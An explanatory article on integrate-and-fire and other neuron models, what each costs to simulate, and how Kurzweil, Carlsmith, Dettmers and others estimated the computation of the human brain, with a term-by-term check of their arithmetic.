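# Integrate-and-fire neuron models and estimates of the brain's computation

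## What is an integrate-and-fire neuron, and what does it cost to run?

An integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple mathematical model of a nerve cell that adds up the cell's inputs as a single voltage, emits a pulse when that voltage crosses a threshold, and then resets the voltage. Neuroscientists use it to simulate large networks because each cell takes little computation. Some well-known estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, including those of the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, rest on a similar picture of the nerve cell. Critics object that real nerve cells do much more than this, so the true figure must be far higher. Judging that objection requires some idea of what the model contains, what richer models add, and how much arithmetic each one needs.

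### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons, or nerve cells, are the brain's main signalling cells. A typical neuron has branches called dendrites, which collect signals from other neurons and carry them to the cell body (the soma). A long, thin fibre called the axon carries the neuron's output away. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite or cell body. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, a neuron often connects to more than 10,000 others, according to the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues.

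The signals are electrical. A neuron's membrane is a good insulator, and at rest the inside of the cell is about 65 millivolts (mV) below the outside. Ion channels, which are protein pores in the membrane, change this voltage by letting through charged atoms such as sodium and potassium. When a signal reaches a synapse, the end of the axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a tiny gap. Receptors on the far side bind the neurotransmitter and open ion channels, either directly or through a chain of reactions inside the cell. The resulting current raises the receiving neuron's voltage at an excitatory synapse and lowers it at an inhibitory one.

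One such arrival, called a synaptic event, typically raises the voltage by only about 1 mV. To trigger a spike, or action potential, the voltage must rise some 20 to 30 mV above rest, which Gerstner and colleagues estimate takes about 20 to 50 input signals within a short window. The voltage then shoots up by about 100 mV and falls back within 1 to 2 milliseconds (ms). This pulse travels down the axon without changing shape, and for a moment afterwards no input, however strong, can trigger another.

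All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so only their number and timing carry information. An integrate-and-fire model can therefore reasonably leave out the mechanisms that produce a spike's shape and just record when each spike occurs.

### The equation and a worked example

Louis Lapicque proposed the ancestor of the model in 1907, nearly half a century before Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how ion channels produce a spike, as Börgers writes in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*. Lapicque was studying the stimulation of frog nerves. The University of Nottingham's mathematicians credit the model's name to Bruce Knight, in the 1960s.

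The simplest integrate-and-fire neuron follows three rules, which the online course Neuro4ML sets out in *Abstract models*. When a spike arrives, the neuron adds that synapse's weight to its voltage. If the voltage exceeds the threshold, the neuron fires. After firing, it resets its voltage to zero. These rules omit the drift of a real neuron's voltage back to rest when no new input arrives. Adding this drift gives the *leaky* integrate-and-fire neuron.

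The leaky version follows from school electricity. In the derivation given in EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, the membrane stores charge, like a capacitor of capacitance C, and lets some of it seep out, like a resistor of resistance R. Any current I that enters the cell must do one or the other. Writing that down and multiplying through by R gives

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the membrane voltage, V_rest is its resting value, and τ = R·C is the membrane time constant, which sets how fast the effect of past input fades. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it up in proportion to the input. The model also includes a threshold. When V reaches it, the model records a spike and resets V to a lower value, usually V_rest.

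Take a neuron with τ = 20 ms, a threshold 15 mV above rest, and a steady drive R·I of 20 mV. Starting from rest, its height above rest after t milliseconds is

V − V_rest = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

The voltage reaches the 15 mV threshold when e^(−t/20) has fallen to one quarter, at t = 20·ln 4, or about 28 ms. It then resets and starts rising again, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. If the drive were 15 mV or less, the leak would balance the input before the voltage crossed the threshold, and the neuron would never fire. If the drive were 30 mV, the interval would be 20·ln 2, or about 14 ms, and the rate would double.

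If each excitatory synaptic event raises the voltage by 1 mV, a steady 20 mV of drive corresponds to about 1,000 events a second (1,000 per second × 1 mV × 0.02 seconds). The model neuron then receives about 28 events for every spike it emits, which is within the biological range of 20 to 50.

A computer cannot follow the curve continuously. It advances in small time steps Δt, and at each step performs one line:

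V ← V + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V + R·I)

With Δt/τ and R·I already in memory, this takes one subtraction, two additions and one multiplication, and then one comparison with the threshold. In the example, with steps of 1 ms, the voltage is 1.00, 1.95 and 2.85 mV above rest after the first three steps. It reaches 14.99 mV above rest after step 27, just below the threshold, and crosses the threshold at step 28.

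Computer scientists measure this work in floating-point operations, which are single additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), the usual source for these figures, counts the same four operations plus the comparison for each simulated millisecond. Counting the comparison as one operation gives five per step. Running one neuron in real time takes 1,000 steps per second, or 5,000 FLOP/s, which is very little compared with the models that follow.

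### More detailed models

The refinement that adds the least computation is adaptation. Many neurons fire quickly when an input begins and then slow down, even though the input stays constant. The *adaptive* integrate-and-fire model imitates this with a second variable, representing a potassium current, that jumps at each spike and holds the voltage down as it slowly fades. A popular variant, the adaptive exponential model, also makes the voltage accelerate near the threshold. *Complex Neuron Dynamics with a Silicon Adaptive Exponential Integrate-and-Fire Neuron*, from the neuromorphic-hardware group Electronic Visions, presents this variant as a way to capture bursting as well as adaptation.

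Eugene Izhikevich's own model, published in 2003, also uses two variables, the voltage V and a recovery variable u:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bV − u)

When V reaches 30 mV, the model sets V to c and adds d to u. Because of the squared term, the voltage keeps rising by itself once it passes a certain point, as it does in a real spike. The 30 mV is therefore the peak of the spike, not its threshold, which lies between −70 and −50 mV and changes with the neuron's recent activity. By choosing a, b, c and d, a modeller can make the same two equations imitate all the known types of cortical neuron. But none of these four numbers corresponds to a particular ion channel, so nobody can measure them directly in a cell.

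The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952 does describe the channels. Its authors built it from measurements on the giant axon of the squid, and its voltage equation reads

C dV/dt = −g_K·n⁴(V − E_K) − g_Na·m³h(V − E_Na) − g_L(V − E_L) + I

The three bracketed terms are the currents through potassium channels, sodium channels and a general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of that channel type, and each E is the voltage at which its current would stop. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and measure how far the channels' "gates" are open. Each has its own differential equation, with rates that depend on the voltage. The equations produce spikes without a threshold rule or a reset. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels shut while potassium channels open, which brings the voltage down again.

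All of these models, including Hodgkin-Huxley, are point neurons because they give the whole cell one voltage, though people often use the term as if it meant "crude neuron". Modelling dendrites requires a compartmental model, which divides the cell into connected pieces, gives each piece its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbours according to the difference in their voltages. This lets one part of the cell do something that another part does not, such as produce a spike confined to a dendrite. Compartmental models can have thousands of pieces, though *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports the view that two to five are enough in many situations. If every piece ran the full Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the amount of computation would rise roughly in proportion to the number of pieces.

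More detailed models are not necessarily more accurate. *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* (2016) applied three simple tests to three published compartmental models of the layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a much-studied cell type in the cortex. It concluded that such models perform poorly outside the specific problems they were designed for. A more detailed model has more parameters to set, and the data needed to set them are often missing.

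### Izhikevich's comparison

In a 2004 paper, Izhikevich ranked these models, except the compartmental ones, and several others by how many features of real neurons each can reproduce and how many operations it needs per simulated millisecond. The table below gives his operation counts for the main point-neuron models. The last column multiplies them by 1,000 to give the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron in real time.

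| Model | Variables | Time step | Operations per simulated ms | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | 4, plus 1 comparison | about 5,000 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | 7 | 7,000 |
| Adaptive integrate-and-fire | 2 | 1 ms | 10 | 10,000 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 1 ms | 13 | 13,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 1.2 million |

The quadratic model replaces the linear leak in the plain integrate-and-fire model with a squared voltage term. Other models in the comparison, which simulate the shape of the spike with fewer or simpler equations than Hodgkin and Huxley's, take between 72 and 600 operations.

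For the other measure Izhikevich drew up a list of 20 features that neurons show when an experimenter injects simple pulses of current. The plain integrate-and-fire model manages three: it fires steadily under a steady input, it fires faster when the input is stronger, and it sums inputs so that near-simultaneous ones are more effective. Among the things it cannot do are these:

- fire a single spike, or a single burst, at the start of an input and then fall silent;
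- fire in repeated bursts;
- slow down under constant input, as the commonest type of excitatory neuron in the cortex does;
- fire a delayed spike, sometimes tens of milliseconds after a brief input that was just strong enough;
- respond selectively to inputs at a preferred rhythm;
- fire on release from inhibition;
- switch between a resting state and a firing state in response to a brief pulse;
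- vary its threshold.

Izhikevich describes the idea that neurons have a fixed threshold as a "common misconception" among people who work on artificial neural networks. In his illustration, a brief pulse that raises the voltage by 10 mV fails to fire the neuron, but the neuron does fire when the same pulse follows a short inhibitory input.

Most of these failures occur because the plain model's state is a single number, which each spike resets. After a reset, the model neuron is in the same state however many times it has fired, so under constant input the intervals between spikes are all equal, and the neuron can neither slow its firing nor burst. Adding a second variable that the reset doesn't erase makes both possible and requires only a few extra operations.

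Izhikevich therefore concludes that the plain model "should be avoided by all means" in simulations. He makes an exception only for mathematicians who want to prove results, since its equation is linear and they can solve it by hand. He recommends the quadratic version for networks of neurons that only integrate, and his own model for the fine timing of cortical spikes.

Izhikevich's advice deserves some weight, but the list records only whether a model can produce a given pattern under an artificial pulse of current, not how often neurons in a working brain use that pattern or how much a network loses without it. Naud and Gerstner start from the opposite position in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, arguing that studying computation does not require modelling every detail of ionic flow. They work with generalised integrate-and-fire models, which add to the plain model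 the few terms it most obviously lacks. The field did not follow Izhikevich's advice either. More than twenty years later, *Improving performance in SNN-based deep reinforcement learning via transition-aware embeddings* (2026) still describes the leaky integrate-and-fire model as a standard for spiking neurons.

### How firm are the costs?

The operation counts have outlasted the advice. A 2026 review of neuromorphic materials, *Dedicated and Reconfigurable Artificial Neurons and Synapses based on Two-Dimensional Materials for Efficient Neuromorphic Application*, repeats that Izhikevich's model needs two orders of magnitude less computation than Hodgkin-Huxley-type models. That ratio is less reliable than it looks, because much of it comes from Izhikevich running his own model in steps of 1 ms and Hodgkin-Huxley in steps of 0.1 ms. Per step, his model takes 13 operations and Hodgkin-Huxley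 takes 120, a factor of nine. About half of those 120 are for six exponential functions, which he counted as ten operations each.

Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, examined whether a 1 ms time step is small enough for the simple models. They found the step size each model needs for an accurate solution, then compared how much computation the models require. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron still required the least, while the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models required about equal amounts.

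The reason is the reset. In the worked example above, the true crossing comes at 27.7 ms, but the simulation registers it only at 28 ms. Each spike adds about a quarter of a millisecond of delay, so by the 36th spike the simulation is about 10 ms late. *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2017) shows the same drift in simulations at 70 spikes a second. After one simulated second, Izhikevich's model run with steps of 0.05 ms lagged a run with very fine steps by nearly a whole interval between spikes. Hodgkin-Huxley, which has no reset to mistime, showed hardly any lag. The same researchers' *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (2020) rated Izhikevich's model the most computationally demanding of those tested, and argued that operation counts are a poor guide to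 a model's real computational demands.

"Accuracy" in these studies means closeness to the exact solution of the model's own equations, not to the behavior of a living neuron. The new rankings show that the amount of computation a model needs depends on what the simulation is for, which a single number such as 13 or 1,200 does not reflect. They do not show that Izhikevich's figures were wrong for coarse simulation, because a simulation that needs only the right number of spikes per second can tolerate a drift of 10 ms.

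Zanichelli and colleagues therefore give ranges. They estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s. The low end is Izhikevich's count of four operations per 1 ms step; repeating them every 0.1 ms would give the high end. For Izhikevich's model, they give 10 to 40 operations for a coarse simulation and hundreds or thousands for a precise one. For the Hodgkin-Huxley model, they give a few hundred to well over a thousand.

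The gap is even smaller on actual machines. Ward and Rhodes (2022), in *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware*, programmed a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating networks of spiking neurons. It took only 8 times as long to run as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and a version with several compartments took 11 times as long. From Izhikevich's counts, one would have expected the first to take about 240 times as long. Part of the reason must be that a computer spends much of its time on things other than arithmetic, such as fetching numbers from memory, and these overheads take up the largest share of the running time in the model with the least arithmetic.

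The figures so far leave out the work of adding up incoming spikes to produce the input current I, which the update line takes as given. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, counts this work separately from the neuron's own update. The neuron updates at every time step, whether or not anything has arrived, while a synapse needs computation only when a spike reaches it. In the simplest treatment, that computation is a single addition of the synapse's weight. Carlsmith takes average firing rates of roughly 0.1 to 1 spike a second, so a neuron with 10,000 input synapses would receive 1,000 to 10,000 spikes a second and need as many additions. That is about as much work as the 5,000 FLOP/s of the plain integrate-and-fire update, and less than one per cent of the Hodgkin-Huxley one.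 Carlsmith's higher allowance is 100 operations per spike at each synapse, partly to cover the gradual rise and decay of the current at a real synapse. At that rate, the synapses of a single neuron would need between 100,000 and a million FLOP/s, and the choice between the plain model and Izhikevich's would make little difference to the total.

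## How did Kurzweil estimate the brain's computation?

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is a single multiplication. In a 1992 column for *Library Journal*, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he took about 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and supposed that every connection performs about 200 calculations a second:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

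The number 10^11 is a 1 followed by 11 zeros, so the result is 20 million billion. Kurzweil used the same figures again in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A count-based estimate, like this one, multiplies the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the events per second and the operations per event. Kurzweil leaves out the last factor because it is one in his estimate.

### What the formula counts

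In the 1992 column, Kurzweil counted the brain's calculations in "connection computations", a unit from artificial neural networks. He compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a specialised computer that processed 128 million connection computations a second, and concluded that the RN100 was 150 million times slower. In a simple network of the kind he describes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), each artificial neuron multiplies every input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A connection computation is the multiplication and addition for one input. If the inputs are spikes, only the addition is needed.

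The formula therefore counts one operation per synaptic event. Kurzweil did not simulate an integrate-and-fire neuron to get it, and it has no terms for voltage, leak or time step. Izhikevich's count implies 5,000 FLOP/s for each leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Updating 10^11 of them would add 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 2.5 per cent of Kurzweil's total, so leaving out these updates makes little difference at the firing rate he used.

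The formula, like the integrate-and-fire model, assumes a point neuron. One addition per event is enough only if every input goes into the same sum, regardless of where on the dendrites it lands and what the neighbouring synapses are doing. If two inputs can have an effect when close together that they can't have when far apart, a simulation also has to compute how they interact. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil credits this view of the neuron to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose unfinished lectures on the computer and the brain appeared in 1958, and who described a neuron's work as a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. Kurzweil adds that more sophisticated models of how neurons combine inputs now exist, but he does not think they overturn the basic idea.

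Other authors had also assumed that each synaptic event takes a fixed amount of computation. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle suggested measuring the brain's power in synapse operations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10^17 operations a second. Bostrom's figures are higher than Kurzweil's, but because such estimates share the same assumption, agreement between them is not evidence that it is right.

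### The two figures in the 2005 book

Kurzweil discussed the estimate more fully in chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He multiplied neurons, connections and rate there too, but he did not base his headline figure on that product.

Kurzweil distinguishes two aims. The first is "functional simulation", which reproduces what a brain region does without simulating each neuron and connection. He thinks this is enough to re-create human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. He compares it to an implantable device that regulates insulin as the pancreas does. The device's designers follow a similar method to the organ's but see no reason to simulate every islet cell. Functional simulation calls for a task-performance estimate, which is the computation sufficient to do what the brain does by any method. The second aim is to "upload" a particular person, with all their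 knowledge, skills and personality. Kurzweil accepts that this may require simulating individual neurons and their parts. It calls for an emulation estimate, which is the computation needed to reproduce the brain's own internal processes at a chosen level of detail.

Kurzweil's main estimate of 10^16 calculations per second is for functional simulation of the brain. He collected three estimates based on particular brain regions, which fell between 10^14 and 10^15. He chose the higher figure of 10^16 to be conservative, because reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage.

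A little later, in the passage on uploading, Kurzweil multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each to get 10^14 connections. He then assumes a "reset time" of 5 milliseconds. A neuron that needs 5 ms to recover from each spike can fire at most 200 times a second, so the total is 2 × 10^16 synaptic events a second, which he rounds to 10^16. This count of synaptic events is different from his headline figure, which is also 10^16 but is a cautious guess at the computation needed to match the brain's abilities.

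Kurzweil then makes an allowance for dendrites. Simulations of neurons, he writes, indicate that each synaptic event needs about 10^3 calculations to capture "nonlinearities" in the dendrites and elsewhere, that is, cases in which inputs together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, sets out the full product, with the rate rounded down to 100 a second:

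10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 events per second × 10^3 calculations per event = 10^19 calculations per second

Kurzweil did account for dendrites, at least in 2005, in an estimate that he treated as an upper bound. He left them out of the 10^16 on which he based his projections, because he expected that a functional simulation would not need to model them. Anyone who objects to his estimates because of dendrites therefore has to show that a thousand calculations per event is too few, or that no method using less computation can reproduce what dendrites contribute to the brain's abilities.

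### Scaling up from one region

The regional estimates behind the headline figure all use the same method. Engineers build a working imitation of one part of the nervous system, or at least estimate how much computation it would need, and then multiply that computation by the size of the whole brain relative to that part.

Kurzweil recounts an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that starts from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About a fifth of the retina's thickness processes the image, detecting edges and motion in about a million small regions. Moravec estimated that it makes ten such detections a second in each region, or ten million in total. He had worked on robot vision for decades and judged that a computer needs about 100 instructions to make one detection as well as the retina does, or 10^9 instructions a second for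 all of them. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of neurons that process the image, so a computer would need 7.5 × 10^13 instructions a second, or about 10^14, to match the whole brain.

Lloyd Watts and his colleagues built software that imitates parts of the human auditory system. The software can locate a sound from the difference between its arrival times at two sensors, as people do with their ears. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as humans do takes 10^11 calculations a second. Kurzweil estimated that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by 1,000 to get 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. If the share is larger than 0.1 per cent, the multiplier and the result would both be smaller.

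A simulation at the University of Texas modeled a piece of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation covered 10^4 neurons and required about 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 per neuron. Kurzweil multiplied this by 10^11 neurons to get about 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

Kurzweil argues that the agreement between these results corroborates the approach. The estimates come from different parts of the nervous system and fall within a factor of ten of each other, which gives the approach some support. But the agreement depends partly on how each estimate is scaled up. Moravec's is scaled by weight and the other two by number of neurons, and these methods can give very different answers. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's latest book, notes that the cerebellum holds about three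 quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. At 10^4 calculations a second per neuron, the cerebellum alone would need 7.5 × 10^14 calculations a second. Scaling that up by volume gives 7.5 × 10^15 for the whole brain, over seven times as much as Kurzweil gets by counting neurons.

The Texas figure may also depend more on neuron models than the other estimates do. Ten thousand calculations per second per neuron is about what the simpler point neuron models require by Izhikevich's count. The figure could therefore reflect the computation needed to simulate simple neurons more than the computation needed to do what the cerebellum does.

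An imitation of the retina may also not do everything the retina does, since the retina may do more than detect edges and motion. The retina may not be typical of the brain, either. Carlsmith gives regional estimates less weight than count-based ones for reasons like these. He notes that some estimates from newer models of retinal neurons, built from deep neural networks, point to higher numbers, but he considers them even weaker evidence. The engineer K. Eric Drexler later reached a lower estimate by comparing several narrow AI tasks with the corresponding work of the nervous system. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that he concluded the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s.

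By 2012 Kurzweil had a method that used a theory of his own. In *How to Create a Mind* he treats the neocortex, the part of the brain he considers responsible for thinking, as a hierarchy of about 300 million "pattern recognizers". Some pick out simple things such as the crossbar of a capital A, and others pick out abstract qualities such as irony. From his experience with a statistical technique for speech and pattern recognition, he estimated that one cycle of one recognizer takes about 3,000 calculations:

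3,000 calculations × 100 cycles per second × 3 × 10^8 recognizers = 9 × 10^13 calculations per second

Kurzweil rounds this to 10^14 and notes that it matches Moravec's figure. The match is weak confirmation. He chose 3,000 as a conservative value and says most simulations need only a fraction of it, so a less cautious choice would have lowered the total. The number of recognizers comes from his theory, and the calculation leaves out the cerebellum.

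Still, Kurzweil came to prefer the lower figure of 10^14. In a self-interview about the 2012 book, on its *About The Author* page, he described his 2005 result as about 10^14 and said he had extended the range to 10^16 to be cautious. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, the 2024 book's estimate is 10^14, a hundredth of the figure he used in 2005. The reviewer reports that if 10^14 is too low, Kurzweil expects computers soon afterwards to be powerful enough to simulate the protein activity in every neuron.

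### Checking the formula term by term

The table recalculates Kurzweil's estimate using current figures for the counts and the rate, but keeps his assumption of one operation per synaptic event.

| Term | Kurzweil's value | Current value | Kurzweil's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 16 per cent too high |
| Synapses in the whole brain | 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 | none, or up to 10 times too low |
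| Events per synapse per second | 200 | 0.1 to 1 | 200 to 2,000 times too high |
| Synaptic events per second | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 20 to 2,000 times too high |

The first two terms need little correction. The university course notes *CS123, Intro to AI* give the usual modern figures of 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Kurzweil's 1,000 per neuron is at the bottom of that range. Cortical neurons often have far more, but most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that receive only a few inputs each, which lowers the average.

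The serious error is in the firing rate. A neuron with a reset time of 5 ms can fire at most 200 times a second, and Kurzweil assumes that every neuron in the brain fires at that maximum all the time. Some neurons do reach it in short bursts, but the average rate is far lower.

Much of the evidence for this comes from the brain's energy use. After each spike, the neuron uses energy to pump sodium and potassium back across its membrane, and the synapses that the spike reaches use energy too. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie worked out how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. He took the cortex's total energy use, subtracted what neurons use to stay alive and hold their resting voltage, and divided the remainder by the energy used by one spike and its effects. This gave an average of about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. Firing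 at 200 a second would take 1,250 times as much energy as the cortex has available for spikes.

Lennie's calculation has several uncertain inputs and covers only the cortex. Recordings from single neurons often show higher rates, but they are biased upwards because experimenters find neurons by their spikes and tend to miss those that rarely fire. Even if the true average were ten times Lennie's figure, Kurzweil's rate would still be more than 100 times too high. Lennie's estimate is near the lower end of Carlsmith's range, which the table uses.

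Merkle's energy calculation supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In many long axons, a spike jumps between gaps in the fibre's insulation called nodes of Ranvier. Merkle estimated that a brain using 10 watts could power about 2 × 10^15 of these jumps a second. To produce Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 synaptic events a second, each jump would have to serve ten synapses on average. That is possible, since one stretch of axon can feed many synapses, but the jumps would leave no energy for anything else.

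The notes for *CS123* repeat the same mistake. They give the brain's computation as 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second and firing rates as 0.1 to 200 spikes a second. Their neuron and synapse counts yield 10^17 only if all 86 billion neurons fire at close to the maximum rate.

A separate estimate supports the corrected range. Computer scientists rate some machines in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can move along the links of a large network. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts treats the brain as such a network and estimates that it performs between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversals a second. This estimate is for the same quantity as the last row of the table and falls within that row's range.

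It is harder to decide how many operations to count per event, and Kurzweil's formula does not help. Carlsmith's higher figure of 100 operations per event would raise the top of the corrected range from 10^15 to 10^17. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the brain's performance, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software. AI Impacts found that a handful of supercomputers had about 500 FLOP/s for every traversal per second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in supercomputers, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar.

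The choice of units adds a smaller uncertainty. Moravec counted computer instructions, Kurzweil counted "calculations", and later authors count floating-point operations. The blogger who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book, and who specializes in making programs run faster, calls a calculation "a pretty slippery item" and recalls that on old mainframes one instruction might take one clock cycle and another six. A sixfold difference is small compared with the error in the firing rate, which is a factor of 200 or more.

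Correcting the rate also means that the formula can no longer leave out the neurons' own updates, which were negligible at 200 events a second. Updating 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons at 5,000 FLOP/s each takes 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is more than the synapses need over most of the corrected range. Together, the updates and the synaptic additions take between 4.4 × 10^14 and 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating the whole brain with the simplest spiking neurons would therefore take between a forty-fifth and a fourteenth of the computation in Kurzweil's original estimate.

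## How have critics challenged Kurzweil's figure, and does their arithmetic hold?

Most of the corrections in the previous section lower Kurzweil's figure, but his critics tend to think it is already far too low. In his 2015 blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 100,000 times Kurzweil's 10^16, and called his estimate a lower bound. Other critics, including the biologist PZ Myers and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, objected instead that nobody understands the brain well enough to copy it.

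### What Dettmers thinks Kurzweil left out

Dettmers describes Kurzweil's model as representing all the brain's information processing by neurons' spikes and the sizes of their synapses. He considers this acceptable for a few decades ago but out of date by 2015. He cites recent findings that dendrites process signals as well as carrying them, that neurons can learn without firing, and that neurons alter their own genome to make the proteins they need. He says these findings raise the estimate of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude.

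The claim about the genome is doubtful. When a reader asked for papers, Dettmers pointed to a study that he said was more about chemical marks attached to DNA than changes to the DNA itself. The claim about dendrites is more serious, but Kurzweil had already partly allowed for it. His 2005 upper bound of 10^19 included 1,000 calculations per synaptic event for dendrites and similar effects. Dettmers doesn't mention this allowance.

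Dettmers replaces Kurzweil's neuron model with an extended version of the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model. In this model, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its recent inputs, converts the sum into a firing rate by a nonlinear rule, and then fires randomly at that rate. Dettmers chose it because it resembles a convolutional network, a kind of artificial neural network used to recognise images.

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so one filter can find an edge anywhere in the image. Another step, max-pooling, keeps only the largest result in each neighbourhood.

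Dettmers compares the input from a neuron's synapses to an image and the dendrites to a filter applied to it. A dendritic spike, an electrical event that starts in a dendrite and may or may not make the whole neuron fire, strengthens the signals in neighbouring branches. He likens this to max-pooling. The cell body then applies a second filter, over time only. He concludes that one neuron resembles a network with two convolutional layers.

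The comparison has a physical basis, because charge spreads along a dendrite by diffusion, and convolution is one way to calculate diffusion. Another way is to advance the voltages in small time steps, as in the update line for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Dettmers accepts that stepping takes little computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He calls convolution "very computationally complex" but prefers it because a convolutional network can learn its weights from data, which he thinks a stepped simulation generally can't do. But researchers now train networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons too, and how easily a model can be trained is a poor guide to how much computation a brain performs.

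### How the post reaches 10^21

Takayuki Muranushi, a reader of the post, wrote out the seven factors in the comments:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Steps per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 |
| Time steps covered by the cell body's filter | 5 |
| Dendrites per neuron | 50 |
| Branches per dendrite | 5 |
| Time steps covered by the dendrites' filter | 5 |

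The last five factors give 62.5 million operations per neuron at each step. Multiplying by 200 steps a second and 86 billion neurons gives exactly 1.075 × 10^21. In effect, the formula pairs every synapse with each of the neuron's 250 branches. It then counts 25 operations per pair, one for each combination of five moments in the synapse's recent past with five in the branch's.

That makes 6,250 operations per synapse per step, about six times the 1,000 per event that Kurzweil assumed in 2005. Dettmers also assumes 8.6 times as many synapses and twice the rate, so the total is more than 100 times Kurzweil's upper bound.

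The formula uses one large neuron to represent all the others, but by the post's own count, about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. Each has about four dendrites and 15 incoming synapses. Another reader, Witali Dunin-Barkowski, noticed that the formula gives every neuron about 10^10 operations a second. He multiplied a granule cell's roughly 500 incoming and outgoing connections by about ten spikes a second and estimated that it needs fewer than 10^4 operations a second.

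The product also differs from totals given elsewhere in the post. It implies 8.6 × 10^14 synapses, while the post gives about 10 trillion (10^13) for the adult brain. The product's figure is better, since current estimates run from 10^14 to 10^15. The product also implies 4.3 trillion dendrites, while the post gives 300 billion. Here the product's figure is harder to defend, because more than half of the neurons have only about four dendrites.

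Substituting both of the post's totals would reduce the result to 8.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That figure would be misleading too, because multiplying two averages undercounts the computation in cells that have both many synapses and many dendrites. The largest of these are the Purkinje cells, which receive the granule cells' output. By the post's figures, the brain has about 100 million Purkinje cells, each with 100,000 synapses and a dendritic filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5. Applying Dettmers's rule to each cell type separately gives 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the Purkinje cells and only 4.5 × 10^16 for the 50 billion granule cells.

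So his total could be similar even with realistic small cells, but about one neuron in 860 would account for nearly all of it. This is because he multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches, so a cell with ten times as many of each needs 100 times the computation.

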